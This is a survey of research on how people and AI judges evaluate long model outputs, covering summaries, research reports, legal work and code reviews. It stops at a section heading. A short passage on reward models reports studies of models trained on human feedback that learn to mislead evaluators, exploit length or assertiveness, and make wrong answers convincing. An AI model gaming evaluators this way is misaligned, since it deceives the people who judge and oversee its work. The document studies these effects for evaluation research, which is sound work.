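Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, argue that readers working from memory can verify only surface-level details. Their solution is to split the book for the judge. A model reads a whole novel and answers a question about one part of it, and the judge checks the answer against only that part, which is about 4,000 tokens long. Measured against experts' labels, the majority vote of three crowd workers was 86.8% accurate at deciding whether an answer included a given fact, but only 67.8% accurate at deciding whether a sentence in the answer was true to the book.

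GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached 98.1% and 91.6% on the same two tasks. An automatic method that used GPT-4o to check sentences against the full novel was 52.9% accurate, close to guessing. Shorter sources made GPT-4o much more accurate, but they didn't make the crowd workers reliable fact-checkers. It's unclear from these figures whether the workers skimmed the passage or found the question too hard. Checking against only one part of the book can also make a true sentence look unsupported if its evidence is in another chapter.

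Errors can be easier to find when a rater sees two summaries side by side. For *LongNovel* (2026), two people checked 204 summaries of texts between 16,000 and 100,000 tokens long. They saw a faithful summary beside one with errors and could consult the source. Their agreement on whether a summary contained errors was 0.902. However, some of the faulty summaries were human summaries rewritten to include errors, so the checkers could find the errors by looking at where the two texts differed. Two summaries that a model writes independently differ almost everywhere, so comparing them helps a rater much less.

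Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, got even more comparisons from each reading of the source. Their test included 300 samples from long Chinese web novels. Three raters judged each sample, and each rater saw six summaries at once, one written by a person and five by models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Ranking six summaries gives 15 pairwise comparisons after one reading of the source, but the rater has to keep six texts apart.

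The raters also scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also handles graded scores and more than two raters. On the novels, alpha ranged from 0.73 for conciseness to 0.84 for informativeness. These values are high partly because the researchers selected for agreement. Only 167 of 787 applicants passed a test that compared their scores with experts' scores, and the final figures exclude raters whose scores later drifted too far from the others'.

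Across the study's five collections, which also covered news, science and law, raters ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases, though the gap was less obvious than in 2021. On a subset of 24 novel samples, human summaries scored 0.40 points higher than the models' average for informativeness and 0.34 higher for faithfulness, but 0.10 lower for coherence. A rater can judge coherence from the summary alone, but has to know the source to notice what is missing or false. Raters who skim a novel are therefore likely to notice the coherence of the models' summaries but miss their omissions and errors.

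## Research reports and professional documents: comparisons that take an hour

A rater who has read a novel can judge any number of summaries of it, but many documents people now request from AI systems have no single source to read. A literature review may draw on dozens of papers, and a sales forecast is hard to judge without knowing the industry, so developers hire experts to compare these documents.

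In three recent studies, two experts who judged the same documents agreed 55% to 71% of the time. Much of the gap between 55% and 71% comes from how the researchers counted ties, and length is only one of several possible causes of the remaining disagreement. These rates therefore don't show that the documents are too long to compare reliably.

### Who compared what, and how long it took

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI studied systems that search the scientific literature and write a report with citations. They hired five experts at about $31 an hour. An expert took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports on the same computer science question, each from a different system, or about 16 minutes for each of the three pairwise comparisons. Two experts ranked the reports for each of 200 questions, and their verdicts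 on a given pair (first better, second better or tie) matched 55.0% of the time.

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected a much larger set of 5,651 report pairs, on questions in Chinese and English, for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. At least three experts from a pool of 16, all with a master's degree or higher, judged each pair and had to choose a winner. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time (a kappa of 0.428), and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs.

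Lv and colleagues suggested that experts spend 10 to 15 minutes on each of these comparisons. They told experts to read both reports in full, one after the other, and then reread them side by side. At the pace in the mouse-tracking study, 15 minutes is enough to read about 2,700 words once, so experts with longer reports must have read faster, skipped text or exceeded the suggested time. Lv and colleagues flagged any pair finished in under three minutes. To limit fatigue, they also capped the work at 30 pairs a day and four hours without a break. Thirty pairs at the suggested pace would still take five to seven and a half hours.

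The longest comparisons are in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations. A task might ask for a legal memo, a slide deck or an engineering drawing, and tasks often come with reference files. The 220 public tasks take professionals an average of 404 minutes each, or nearly seven hours. The people who wrote the tasks supplied that figure, and others in the same occupation checked it. Elsewhere the paper gives a mean of 9.5 hours for the same tasks.

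Experts in the relevant occupation then compared unlabelled deliverables from models and from a human professional. A comparison took over an hour on average, and 109 minutes the first time an expert graded a given task. Later comparisons on the same task were probably quicker because the expert already knew the request and the files. Two experts agreed 71% of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested seven models, sampled each one three times per task and had three experts grade every sample, which makes 13,860 comparisons. At an hour each, that is between six and seven years of full-time work. In the October 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with deliverables that won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons.

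The researchers also used the 109 minutes to estimate whether a professional saves time by trying a model first and doing the task alone if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time to do the task alone

GPT-5 beat the human deliverable 39.0% of the time and took about four minutes per task. Trying it first would therefore take an expected 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 11% less than working without it. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, so trying it first would take longer than doing the task without the model. Even a model that took no time would have to win more than 27% of the time (109 / 404) for trying it first to save time. The 109 minutes probably overstates the review time, since it comes from graders who were comparing at least two deliverables and a professional would be reviewing one.

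### What the rankings could settle

Hwang and colleagues collected their rankings to check an automatic judge. The judge, a language model, scored every report on four qualities and averaged them:

- coverage, the share of necessary points that the report includes
- relevance, the share of paragraphs that address the question
- citation precision, the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to
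- citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support

The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare the judge's ranking with the experts' ranking. Tau is 1 when two rankings put every pair in the same order, 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they reverse, and −1 when they reverse every pair. For the average results of whole systems, tau was 0.40, or 0.60 on the comparisons where both experts agreed. For individual reports, the corresponding values were 0.25 and 0.36.

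Whole systems are easier to rank than individual reports because averaging cancels some of the noise in single verdicts. Suppose experts prefer system A's report to system B's on 60% of questions. A single comparison will favor A only 60% of the time, but the majority of 100 independent comparisons will do so about 97% of the time. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that the experts share, such as a preference for reports with many headings.

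The system-level figures are also sensitive to any one unusual system, because six systems form only 15 pairs. The experts ranked the research assistant Elicit fifth, while the automatic judge ranked it second. Without Elicit, tau rises from 0.40 to 0.70, and to 1.00 where the experts agreed. The researchers suspect that reformatting all the reports to look the same made Elicit's less attractive to readers.

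The experts' verdict on a single report was too uncertain to serve as the right answer. The automatic judge matched an expert on 51.6% of pairs, almost as often as a second expert did, so much of the mismatch reflects disagreement among the experts. A report may also win a comparison for its citations despite leaving out half the answer, so a developer would be wrong to read the win as a sign of good coverage.

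The researchers had experts rate separate qualities of the reports before ranking them. For each report, the expert ticked irrelevant passages, scored coverage from 1 to 5, checked the citations for five to eight central claims, and gave short ratings of qualities such as organisation and flow. A set of three reports took 90 minutes, including the final ranking, so the separate ratings added about 14 minutes per report.

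Four experts each did this for five questions chosen to be close to their field. The percentages below show how often the automatic judge's score for a quality gave the same winner, or the same tie, as the expert's judgment.

| Quality scored by the automatic judge | Match with the expert's overall ranking | Match with the expert's rating of that quality |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 25.0% | 58.3% |
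| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% |

The judge's coverage score was almost unrelated to which report an expert preferred overall, but it matched the expert's own view of coverage reasonably well. The pattern was similar when the experts each wrote five questions on subjects they knew intimately. On those questions, the judge's coverage score agreed with the experts' overall preference in 25.3% of pairs and with their view of coverage in 60.0%. For relevance, agreement rose from 22.7% to 54.7%, while for citations it barely changed. With 60 pairs in the first group and 75 in the second, only the larger differences are convincing.

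The expert and the judge disagreed on citations partly because they had picked different claims to check. When 15 other researchers assessed 80 claims that the judge had also assessed, they agreed with it 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported.

Separate ratings therefore show what an automatic judge is measuring. The study doesn't establish that two people agree more about coverage than about which report is better, because each expert rated different questions. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) had already recommended replacing the single overall score with ratings of qualities such as factuality and completeness, after experts in seven fields compared pairs of long answers and explained their choices.

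### Whether length caused the disagreement

The three agreement rates are not directly comparable, because the researchers treated ties differently. Lv and colleagues did not allow ties. Patwardhan and colleagues allowed them and gave half credit when one expert declared a tie and the other chose a winner. Hwang and colleagues counted that case as a disagreement.

Hwang and colleagues write that giving half credit when only one expert declares a tie would raise their agreement figure from 55.0% to 82.9%, but this can't be right. The experts' verdicts differed on 45.0% of comparisons, so half credit for every one of them would add 22.5 points and give 77.5%. The 82.9% figure is consistent with full credit, which would mean that only one expert declared a tie on 27.9% of comparisons and that the experts chose opposite winners on 17.1%. Half credit would then give about 69%. If the researchers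 instead left the tie cases out of the calculation, half credit would give about 72%.

| | Hwang and colleagues | Lv and colleagues | Patwardhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Scientific reports by AI systems | Research reports by AI systems | Professional work by models and people |
| Time per comparison | About 16 min, in rankings of three | 10–15 min suggested | Over an hour |
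| Ties | Allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Published agreement | 55.0% | 71.4% | 70.8% |
| Agreement with half credit for a tie against a win | About 69–72%, recalculated | 71.4%, as there were no ties | 70.8% |

Counted in a similar way, all three agreement rates are roughly 70%, although the comparisons took anywhere from 10 minutes to over an hour. The rates are still only roughly comparable, because two experts who both find a pair equal agree when ties are allowed but may split when they have to pick a winner.

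Agreement also depends on how different the candidates are. Hwang and colleagues recalculated it for selected pairs of systems, with the same experts and tie rule. Agreement was 55.3% for the two systems that the experts ranked highest and 73.1% for the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked systems. This 18-point gap is larger than any difference between the three studies. It may partly reflect differences in report length, but a clear difference in quality is the simpler explanation.

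Lv and colleagues deliberately paired reports of similar quality, because a model learns little from a pair with an obvious winner. They generated several reports per question, removed those with evident errors or poor organisation, and kept the two best. Their 71.4% would presumably have been higher with random pairs.

In GDPval, agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. Some of this agreement is due to chance. If two graders each picked GPT-4o's deliverable at random 12.5% of the time and the human's otherwise, they would agree on about 78% of comparisons. Comparisons are closer when the model is better. When new graders reviewed GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, they preferred the model's version in 23% of their ratings. If this pattern holds, agreement will fall as models improve, even if the documents stay the same length.

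The experts in the Allen Institute study also had different standards. One expert's rankings most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's depended more on whether citations supported the claims. No expert rated more than ten questions this way, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

Differences in judgment persisted even when raters knew the subject better. In a follow-up, experts reconsidered 151 passages where they and the automatic judge had disagreed about relevance, and they insisted on their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Experts judging answers to their own questions had the clearest idea of what the report should contain, yet they mostly called the remaining differences subjective, meaning that another reader could reasonably disagree. Those working on someone else's question were more willing to adopt the judge's answer.

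The larger dataset shows the same pattern across topics. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.476 for science and technology, but 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. With a forced choice between two reports, that range corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 67% to 75%. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to how far experts can verify the content, but their figures don't rule out that reports on some topics were longer or more evenly matched.

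Raters may agree more when they share a standard. For *LFQA-E* (2024), ten people with relevant training used a reference answer to compare long answers to questions, focusing on facts and completeness. Their kappa was about 0.65, with ties allowed. Screening may explain part of this result, since the raters had to reach 90% consistency on 35 practice items before starting. Lv and colleagues also screened their experts, but required only 80% on 20 practice pairs.

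Across studies, agreement does not fall steadily as texts get longer. The undergraduates comparing short stories agreed barely more often than chance, while raters who had read whole novels agreed about the summaries nearly 80% of the time. Hwang and colleagues list other tests in which experts compared long answers or reports, with published agreement between 68% and 84%. The studies differ too much in their tasks and tie rules to show how length affects agreement, but their results suggest that length alone is a poor predictor of it.

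None of the three studies varied length while keeping everything else the same, so length may still affect how reliable the judgments are. To test this, researchers could give the same experts some pairs in full and others in a shortened form that keeps the main differences between the reports, then swap the versions for a second group. Some pairs would need a known answer, since agreement doesn't measure accuracy.

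Mei and colleagues found that, in the wider literature on long-form text, only 51% of papers that used more than one rater reported any measure of agreement between raters.

### Splitting the judgment or sampling the document

If a report is too long to judge as a whole, raters can judge it in smaller pieces. In *LongEval* (2023), Krishna and colleagues proposed guidelines for doing this with long summaries. They had surveyed 162 papers on long-form summarisation and found that 73% did no human evaluation of the models' output. Their guidelines cover faithfulness, or whether a summary is true to its source. Raters judge small units such as clauses, and those judgments are combined into a score for the summary, instead of each rater giving one overall score. This reduced the standard deviation between raters' scores from 18.5 to 6.8.

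The finer method achieves part of that improvement by removing differences in how raters use a scale. Two raters who agree about the text may still score it 60 and 80. If they instead mark 20 clauses as true or false and differ on one, their scores are only five points apart. That is useful, but the narrower spread doesn't in itself show that raters found more of the errors.

Judging every clause takes longer, so Krishna and colleagues also tested partial annotation. Scores based on half of the judgments had a Kendall's tau of 0.89 with scores based on all of them, so about 95% of pairs came out in the same order. Because the full set includes that half, tau would be about 0.5 even if the judgments were pure noise. The observed value is well above that, so half of the clauses carried most of the information about how the summaries ranked.

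*CQA-Eval* (2025) describes a later test on answers to clinical questions several paragraphs long. Experts needed about four minutes to rate an answer as a whole and seven minutes and 40 seconds to rate it sentence by sentence. Rating only three sentences took about as long as rating the whole answer, and experts agreed with each other about as much as when they rated every sentence. Scores from three sentences had a correlation above 0.8 with scores from six, but if the three sentences are among the six, noise alone would produce a correlation of about 0.7, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

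Sampling works best for estimating how common errors are, and is poor at finding one serious error. If a report contains 200 claims and a single wrong one reverses its conclusion, a rater who checks eight claims at random has a 4% chance of finding it. Choosing the most central claims, as the Allen Institute's experts did, should improve the odds, but only if the rater recognises which claims the conclusion depends on, and that usually requires reading the report.

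Coverage needs a different method, since a sample of sentences can't show what a report left out. One solution is to list the necessary points beforehand. For *Summary of a Haystack* (2024), two of the researchers and two professional annotators judged whether 35 summaries covered particular insights from such a list, 240 judgments in all. Their coverage scores had an average correlation of 0.77, and they needed only four minutes per summary. When they agreed that a summary covered an insight, they picked the same bullet point as evidence 95% of the time.

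The four minutes don't include making the list. For an open research question, somebody has to work out what a good answer should contain, which is a large part of writing one. Language models may be able to do some of this work. Hwang and colleagues pooled suggestions from language models into a list for each question, and experts preferred these lists to human-written ones. In comparisons that also included lists from a single prompted model, the pooled lists won 70% of the time and the human-written lists won 28%.

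Once a rater has judged the pieces, someone still has to decide how much each one counts. Lv and colleagues tested several ways of doing this. They had a language model score both reports in a pair against a weighted list of criteria, then checked how often the higher-scoring report was the one the experts had preferred. With a general list that people had written for all reports, the scores matched the experts' choice 48.8% of the time, about as often as a coin flip. The match rate was 60.8% with lists that GPT-5 wrote for each question, and 65.7% with lists written by a smaller model trained on the experts' comparisons.

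The language model that did the scoring may have caused some of the failures, and the test set contained only about 565 pairs, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly four points. Even so, a fixed checklist is a poor substitute for the experts' overall judgment. The criteria that matter vary by question, and in this project the best guide to them was experts' earlier comparisons of whole reports.

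## How length and presentation sway comparisons

An expert's overall verdict may be a better guide than a fixed checklist, but it may still depend partly on which report is longer. Length bias is a preference for longer outputs beyond what their quality justifies. It is hard to measure because longer documents are often better, for instance because they cover an exception that a shorter one omits. A recent study of legal work addressed this by having lawyers compare pairs of outputs, then reversing which output in each pair was longer.

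### Lawyers comparing legal work

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 51 lawyers to judge AI-written legal work. The lawyers had 3 to 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. The 30 tasks came from the legal AI company Harvey and resembled work at large US firms, such as explaining to a client how a merger affects employees' shares.

Work like this has no answer key, so the researchers built in differences in quality. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. A lawyer with over 30 years of practice found the differences realistic, and GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent output to the good one 69 times out of 100. But the levels describe what the researchers asked for, so an "excellent" output may not always have been better.

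For each task, a lawyer received one output from each level. The lawyer either compared them in all three pairs or scored each against a checklist that legal experts had written for the task.

| | Comparison | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 min | 4.73 min |
| Higher-level output preferred or scored higher | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |

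Comparisons took less than half the time and matched the intended order more often. The 0.908 correlation looks stronger than the 66.9% because it pools many lawyers' judgments, but a shared preference for longer outputs could produce a high correlation by itself.

The lawyers probably skimmed when comparing outputs. The published length ratios and word-count gaps suggest that the three outputs were very roughly 1,000, 1,400 and 2,000 words long. Three comparisons at the median pace take under six minutes, so a lawyer would have to read about 750 words a minute to get through all three outputs once, with no time to check the source documents. Scoring three outputs with the checklist takes about 14 minutes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons may have been quick partly because lawyers used shortcuts such as favouring the longer output.

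### Reversing which output was longer

In the original pairs, the higher-level output was also the longer one 99.3% of the time. A rater who always picked the longer output would have matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers did, so the lawyers weren't following length alone. But these pairs can't be used to measure how much length influenced them.

The researchers had 12 of the lawyers return for 300 comparisons based on pairs they had already judged. The excellent output stayed the same, but Claude lengthened the intermediate output to exceed it by about as many words as it had fallen short. For example, if the excellent output had 2,000 words and the intermediate one had 1,000, the new target was 3,000. The lawyers had chosen the excellent output in 70.3% of the original pairs, but chose it in only 43.7% after the rewrite.

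Yang and colleagues used a simple model to estimate how much of the original preference was associated with length. L is the part associated with length and Q is everything else:

original win rate = 50% + Q + L

win rate after reversal = 50% + Q − L

Half the difference between the two win rates gives an L of 13.3 percentage points, which leaves 7.0 points for Q. Length was therefore associated with about 66% of the excellent outputs' original 20.3-point advantage over chance. Under the model, these outputs would win 57% of comparisons if neither output were longer. With only 12 lawyers, the estimate is imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for length's share runs from about 44% to 94%.

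The calculation assumes that being longer helps the excellent output as much as being shorter hurts it, and that rewriting changes nothing else. Both assumptions are doubtful. If the extra 2,000 words in the example added useful analysis, the lower-level output improved, and the estimated effect of length would wrongly include that improvement. If they were padding that irritated the lawyers, the estimate would be too low. The effect may also depend on the ratio between the lengths, which in the example is 2 to 1 before the reversal and 1.5 to 1 after it.

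Yang and colleagues warn that the 66% is not a measure of length bias, because good legal work often needs room for unusual cases and careful reasoning. Their prompt also asked for completeness, so some of the extra length was part of the quality they wanted.

The checklist scores are some evidence that the extra words added little. When the researchers compared excellent and intermediate outputs on individual criteria that award points, the scores were equal 75.4% of the time. The excellent output scored higher 14.1% of the time and lower 10.5%, despite typically being about twice as long. In a sample of five checklists, most criteria concerned the qualities named in the prompt, especially completeness. The experts who wrote the checklists may still have overlooked what made the longer outputs better. Lawyers who scored the same output also agreed only moderately.

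Haste doesn't fully explain the preference for length, since lawyers favoured longer outputs slightly less when they worked quickly. On tasks they finished faster than the median, they chose the higher-level output, which was nearly always the longer one, in 64.9% of comparisons, against 70.8% on slower tasks. Lawyers with at least 20 years of experience chose it only 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The most experienced group had just seven lawyers, so this difference may be chance, but some may prefer a shorter memo.

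### Earlier evidence from human raters

Studies from 2023 and 2024 had already found that length and tone influence raters, although they used much shorter texts. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write answers of about 50 or 100 words to 40 general questions, then edited them to contain the intended mistakes. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. The researchers then converted people's comparisons into Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess, so each version of an answer gained points when people preferred it.

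| Version of the answer | Crowd workers' rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammatical errors but no factual ones, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

Crowd workers rated the longer answers with major factual errors 55 Elo points above the short correct ones, which gives the longer answers an expected score of 58% in a direct comparison, counting a tie as half a win. Experts rated the short correct answers 137 points higher, for an expected score of 69%. The experts' ratings are rough because they made only 200 comparisons across 12 versions. The comparison also doesn't isolate length bias, because a 50-word answer leaves out useful detail, and Wu and Aji note that level of detail was one of the criteria. But the comparison does show that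 crowd workers gave factual errors too little weight.

Longer answers don't always gain a bigger advantage as the gap in length grows. In *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), native speakers of ten Indian languages used their phones to compare answers from 30 models. They tended to prefer the longer answer, and the preference grew with the gap in length but weakened once the gap exceeded 100 words. Answers had a limit of 300 words, and the researchers suspect that some of the longest contained gibberish. The lawyers' choices showed no clear trend as the gap grew. They chose the higher-level output in 64.0% of pairs with the smallest gaps, up to 337 words, and in 65.7% of pairs with gaps above about 960 words.

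A confident tone can also hide errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make models write either cautiously or with authority. Crowd workers marked factual errors in the responses, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. The crowd workers missed errors in general, but missed more when the response sounded assertive. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores from a separate group of raters (0.68). This correlation doesn't show which caused the other, since raters may perceive a good answer as more assertive.

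Asking about each quality separately may not solve the problem. In another part of the study, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though the researchers had told them to judge facts independently of the prompt. Their poor impression of the response seems to have affected how they judged its facts. Wu and Aji similarly found that separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language did not significantly improve crowd workers' judgments.

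There is less evidence on formatting. Watts and colleagues noticed in some examples that raters liked well-formatted answers, and Hwang and colleagues suspected that layout had influenced their experts too. Yang and colleagues predicted lawyers' choices from surface features, including word count, readability and the number of headings and list items, with an AUC of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Word count alone could account for most of that, because lawyers chose the longer output about two-thirds of the time. An experiment that changed only the headings and lists would be more informative.

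### AI judges have their own biases

Language models that judge other models' outputs can also favour length, but studies differ on whether they do so more than people. In Wu and Aji's study, GPT-4 had the strongest preference for longer answers and human experts had the weakest. Unlike the crowd workers, though, GPT-4 rated longer answers with major errors well below short correct ones. In *PARIKSHA*, people were slightly more biased towards length than GPT-4.

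High accuracy on the legal outputs could reflect length bias. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher-level output in 89.0% of comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did. It may have recognised better legal analysis, but a judge that always chose the longer output would have scored even higher. The length reversal was tested on lawyers, so its results can't show whether an AI judge is responding to the analysis or the length.

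The method of judging can reverse the effect. When GPT-5.4 scored the legal outputs with checklists, it gave longer ones slightly more points for what they included but deducted more for faults such as irrelevant or invented material. As a result, the higher-level output scored higher only 42.7% of the time, although GPT-5.4 had preferred it in 59.9% of direct comparisons. A developer who finds length bias in a reward model therefore needs to know whether people or AI judges supplied the labels, and how they judged the outputs.

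### How a reward model learns the preference

Comparisons don't include the raters' reasons, so a reward model can learn the wrong reason. If the better legal memo is nearly always the longer one, scoring memos by length can explain the labels almost as well as scoring them by legal analysis, and adding more pairs of the same kind wouldn't resolve the ambiguity.

In the usual reward-model formula, the lawyers' original 70.3% preference for excellent outputs corresponds to a lead of 0.86 points. Once lengthened, the lower-level outputs won 56.3% of comparisons, a lead of 0.25 points over the excellent ones. A language model trained to maximise these scores would do better by expanding a mediocre memo than by writing an excellent one. This is only an illustration, because the researchers did not train a model on these comparisons.

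Training on human feedback could make models sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models whose responses received similar quality scores. They call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other aspects of their training.

A model might also learn to make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with rewards designed to imitate human approval. People then had a few minutes to decide whether a single answer about a long passage, or a single program, was correct. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved the outputs more often and made more mistakes when judging them.

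That finding is now in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and suggest that much of the result may be due to major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't question the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but the original experiment is not reliable evidence of how large the effect is.

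### Preferences that the opening can predict

A reward model may also need only part of each response to predict which one is preferred. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut off the end of both responses in each pair and trained reward models on what remained. On one dataset, a model trained on the first 40% of each response scored 76.4% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% for a model trained on full responses. A model trained on only the first 25% scored 69.9%.

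The three main collections are poor evidence about readers, so this may not show that people decide before they reach the end. Qi and colleagues say that language models were used to produce the collections, but they also describe the preferences in one of them as human-annotated, so the paper doesn't make clear who or what chose the winners.

They also tested a fourth collection, SHP, in which people wrote the responses and supplied the preferences. A reward model trained on the full responses scored 70.1%, compared with 70.6% for the first half and 67.1% for the first quarter. The pattern holds for human labels too, but it doesn't show how far people read. Someone who starts out writing clearly and accurately usually continues to, so the opening can predict the choice of a rater who reads every word. Cutting both responses by the same percentage also leaves the longer one longer, so the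 reward model could still learn a preference for length.

The skipped words in the mouse-tracking study are more direct evidence of how far people read. With long reports, a reward model may learn to rely on the opening and miss a serious error near the end. Qi and colleagues themselves warn that training on shortened responses may improve test scores while moving models further from human values.

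### What a length correction can remove

Developers can try to remove length bias by estimating how much raters favour longer outputs and subtracting that amount from the reward. This works if the preference is unrelated to quality, but if raters prefer longer outputs because they are more complete, the correction also reduces the reward for completeness.

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of memos, each with one long memo and one short one. In 50 pairs, the long memo includes an exception the client needs to know about, and it wins 45 times. In the other 50, both memos contain the same information, and the long one wins 25 times. These raters have no length bias, because length makes no difference when the content is equal. Yet the long memo wins 70 of the 100 comparisons, and a developer who looks only at length would treat the whole advantage as bias.

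In the reward-model formula, a 70% win rate is a lead of 0.85 points. The developer subtracts this from the longer memo's lead in every pair:

| Longer memo | Raters' actual preference for it | Predicted preference after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the needed exception | 90% | 79% |
| Has the same information as the shorter memo | 50% | 30% |

The correction gives the exception less weight than the raters did and penalises extra words they didn't mind. A language model trained on the corrected scores would be rewarded less for including the exception and could learn to leave such details out.

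A better correction needs pairs in which the longer memo isn't usually the more complete one. Developers could create them by padding a memo, or by removing a necessary point while keeping the length the same. Someone would have to check the content, since the legal study shows how hard it is to change length alone. Telling raters to judge how well each output uses its length, as OpenAI did with book summaries, addresses the same problem before the labels reach the reward model.

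## Long code changes: what reviewers miss

A program can appear to work and still have faults that stay hidden until a user does something unusual, so software teams review each change before they merge it into the shared code. A developer proposes edits to one or more files in a pull request, and a colleague reads them.

Most research on how well people review code changes concerns one change at a time. A rater comparing two candidates has to review both, so whatever makes reviewers miss a bug in a single change should affect the rater too. The effect on the final choice is harder to predict, because a rater can stop early if one candidate plainly doesn't work, and missing the same bug in both may not change which one the rater picks.

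### Bugs that no single file shows

Review tools usually list the edited files alphabetically and show the changed lines in each. The reviewer has to work out what the author wanted, follow how the files depend on one another and think of inputs the author forgot.

Suppose a developer at an online shop edits two files. In prices.py, a function that used to return prices in pounds now returns them in pence. In checkout.py, the developer tidies some code but keeps a line that adds 5 to the price for delivery. A £20 order should cost £25, but the program now adds 5 to 2,000 and charges £20.05. Neither file looks wrong by itself. The review tool lists files alphabetically, so the reviewer reads the delivery line in checkout.py before learning that the unit has changed. If the developer hadn't edited checkout.py, the tool wouldn't show it.

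Researchers call a bug like this delocalised. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, cite an experiment by Baum and colleagues in which reviewers with more working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind during a task, were better at finding delocalised bugs. Working memory made little difference for other kinds of bug. In a comparison, the rater also has to remember which version uses pence and which still uses pounds.

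### Later bugs in 330,000 pull requests

If reviewers lose track as they go, they should miss more bugs in files near the end of the list. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) looked for this pattern in 330,343 multi-file pull requests from 182 GitHub projects.

Nobody knows how many bugs those reviews missed, so the researchers looked for signs of them in later changes. For each file, they found the next pull request that changed it. If a developer's note about that change contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "crash", they assumed the earlier review had probably missed something.

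| Files compared | Share that next appeared in a bug fix |
|---|---|
| First in the list | 56.7% |
| Thirtieth in the list | 61.5% |
| In pull requests with 2–3 files | Over 60% |
| In pull requests with 10 files | 35.1% |
| In the largest pull requests (20 files or more) | Over 59% |

They also counted reviewers' comments as a rough measure of attention. Each additional file in a pull request reduced the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, the odds for a file in a ten-file change are about half those for a file in a two-file change. If reviewers wrote the same number of comments however large the change, the odds would be roughly a fifth of those in the two-file change, at least where comments are rare. Reviewers therefore seem to do more work on larger changes, but not enough to keep up with the number of files.

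Files that drew comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. Those that later appeared in a bug fix had 12% higher odds of having received a comment, or 17% after Rahman and colleagues accounted for pull request size. They call this an "attention-effectiveness gap".

Comments could still prevent bugs. Reviewers presumably comment most on complicated files, which are also the most likely to contain bugs. Suppose comments cut the chance of a later fix from 80% to 65% in complicated files, while simple files without comments have a 55% chance. The files with comments would still be more likely to need a fix, even though the comments had prevented many bugs. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't control for complexity or for how much each file changes.

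The effect of file order is also hard to isolate. Only large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so comparing first files with thirtieth files partly compares small changes with large ones. Alphabetical order may also separate files by the work they do, since a folder called "core" comes before one called "utils". Files that later appeared in a bug fix had an average position of 8.95, only slightly later than the 8.58 average for the rest. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, only 42% of reviewers reported following the default order, which would weaken any real effect.

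The dip at ten files is much larger. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context and very large ones overload them. Alternatively, ten-file changes may often be of a particular kind, such as a routine update that a project repeats across the same ten files. The researchers don't recommend ten files as a target, and splitting a thirty-file change into three arbitrary parts could easily separate the two halves of a bug like the one in the delivery charge.

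The overall figures need similar caution. For about 57% of the files in the analysis, the next change was a bug fix, but the analysis includes only files that somebody changed again (an average of 2.3 per pull request), so it leaves out files that worked and needed no further edits. Two experienced developers checked a sample of 384 edits and nearly always agreed with the keyword labels, which confirms that the later edits were bug fixes. However, the bugs may have existed before the review or come from a new requirement.

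### An experiment that moved the bugs

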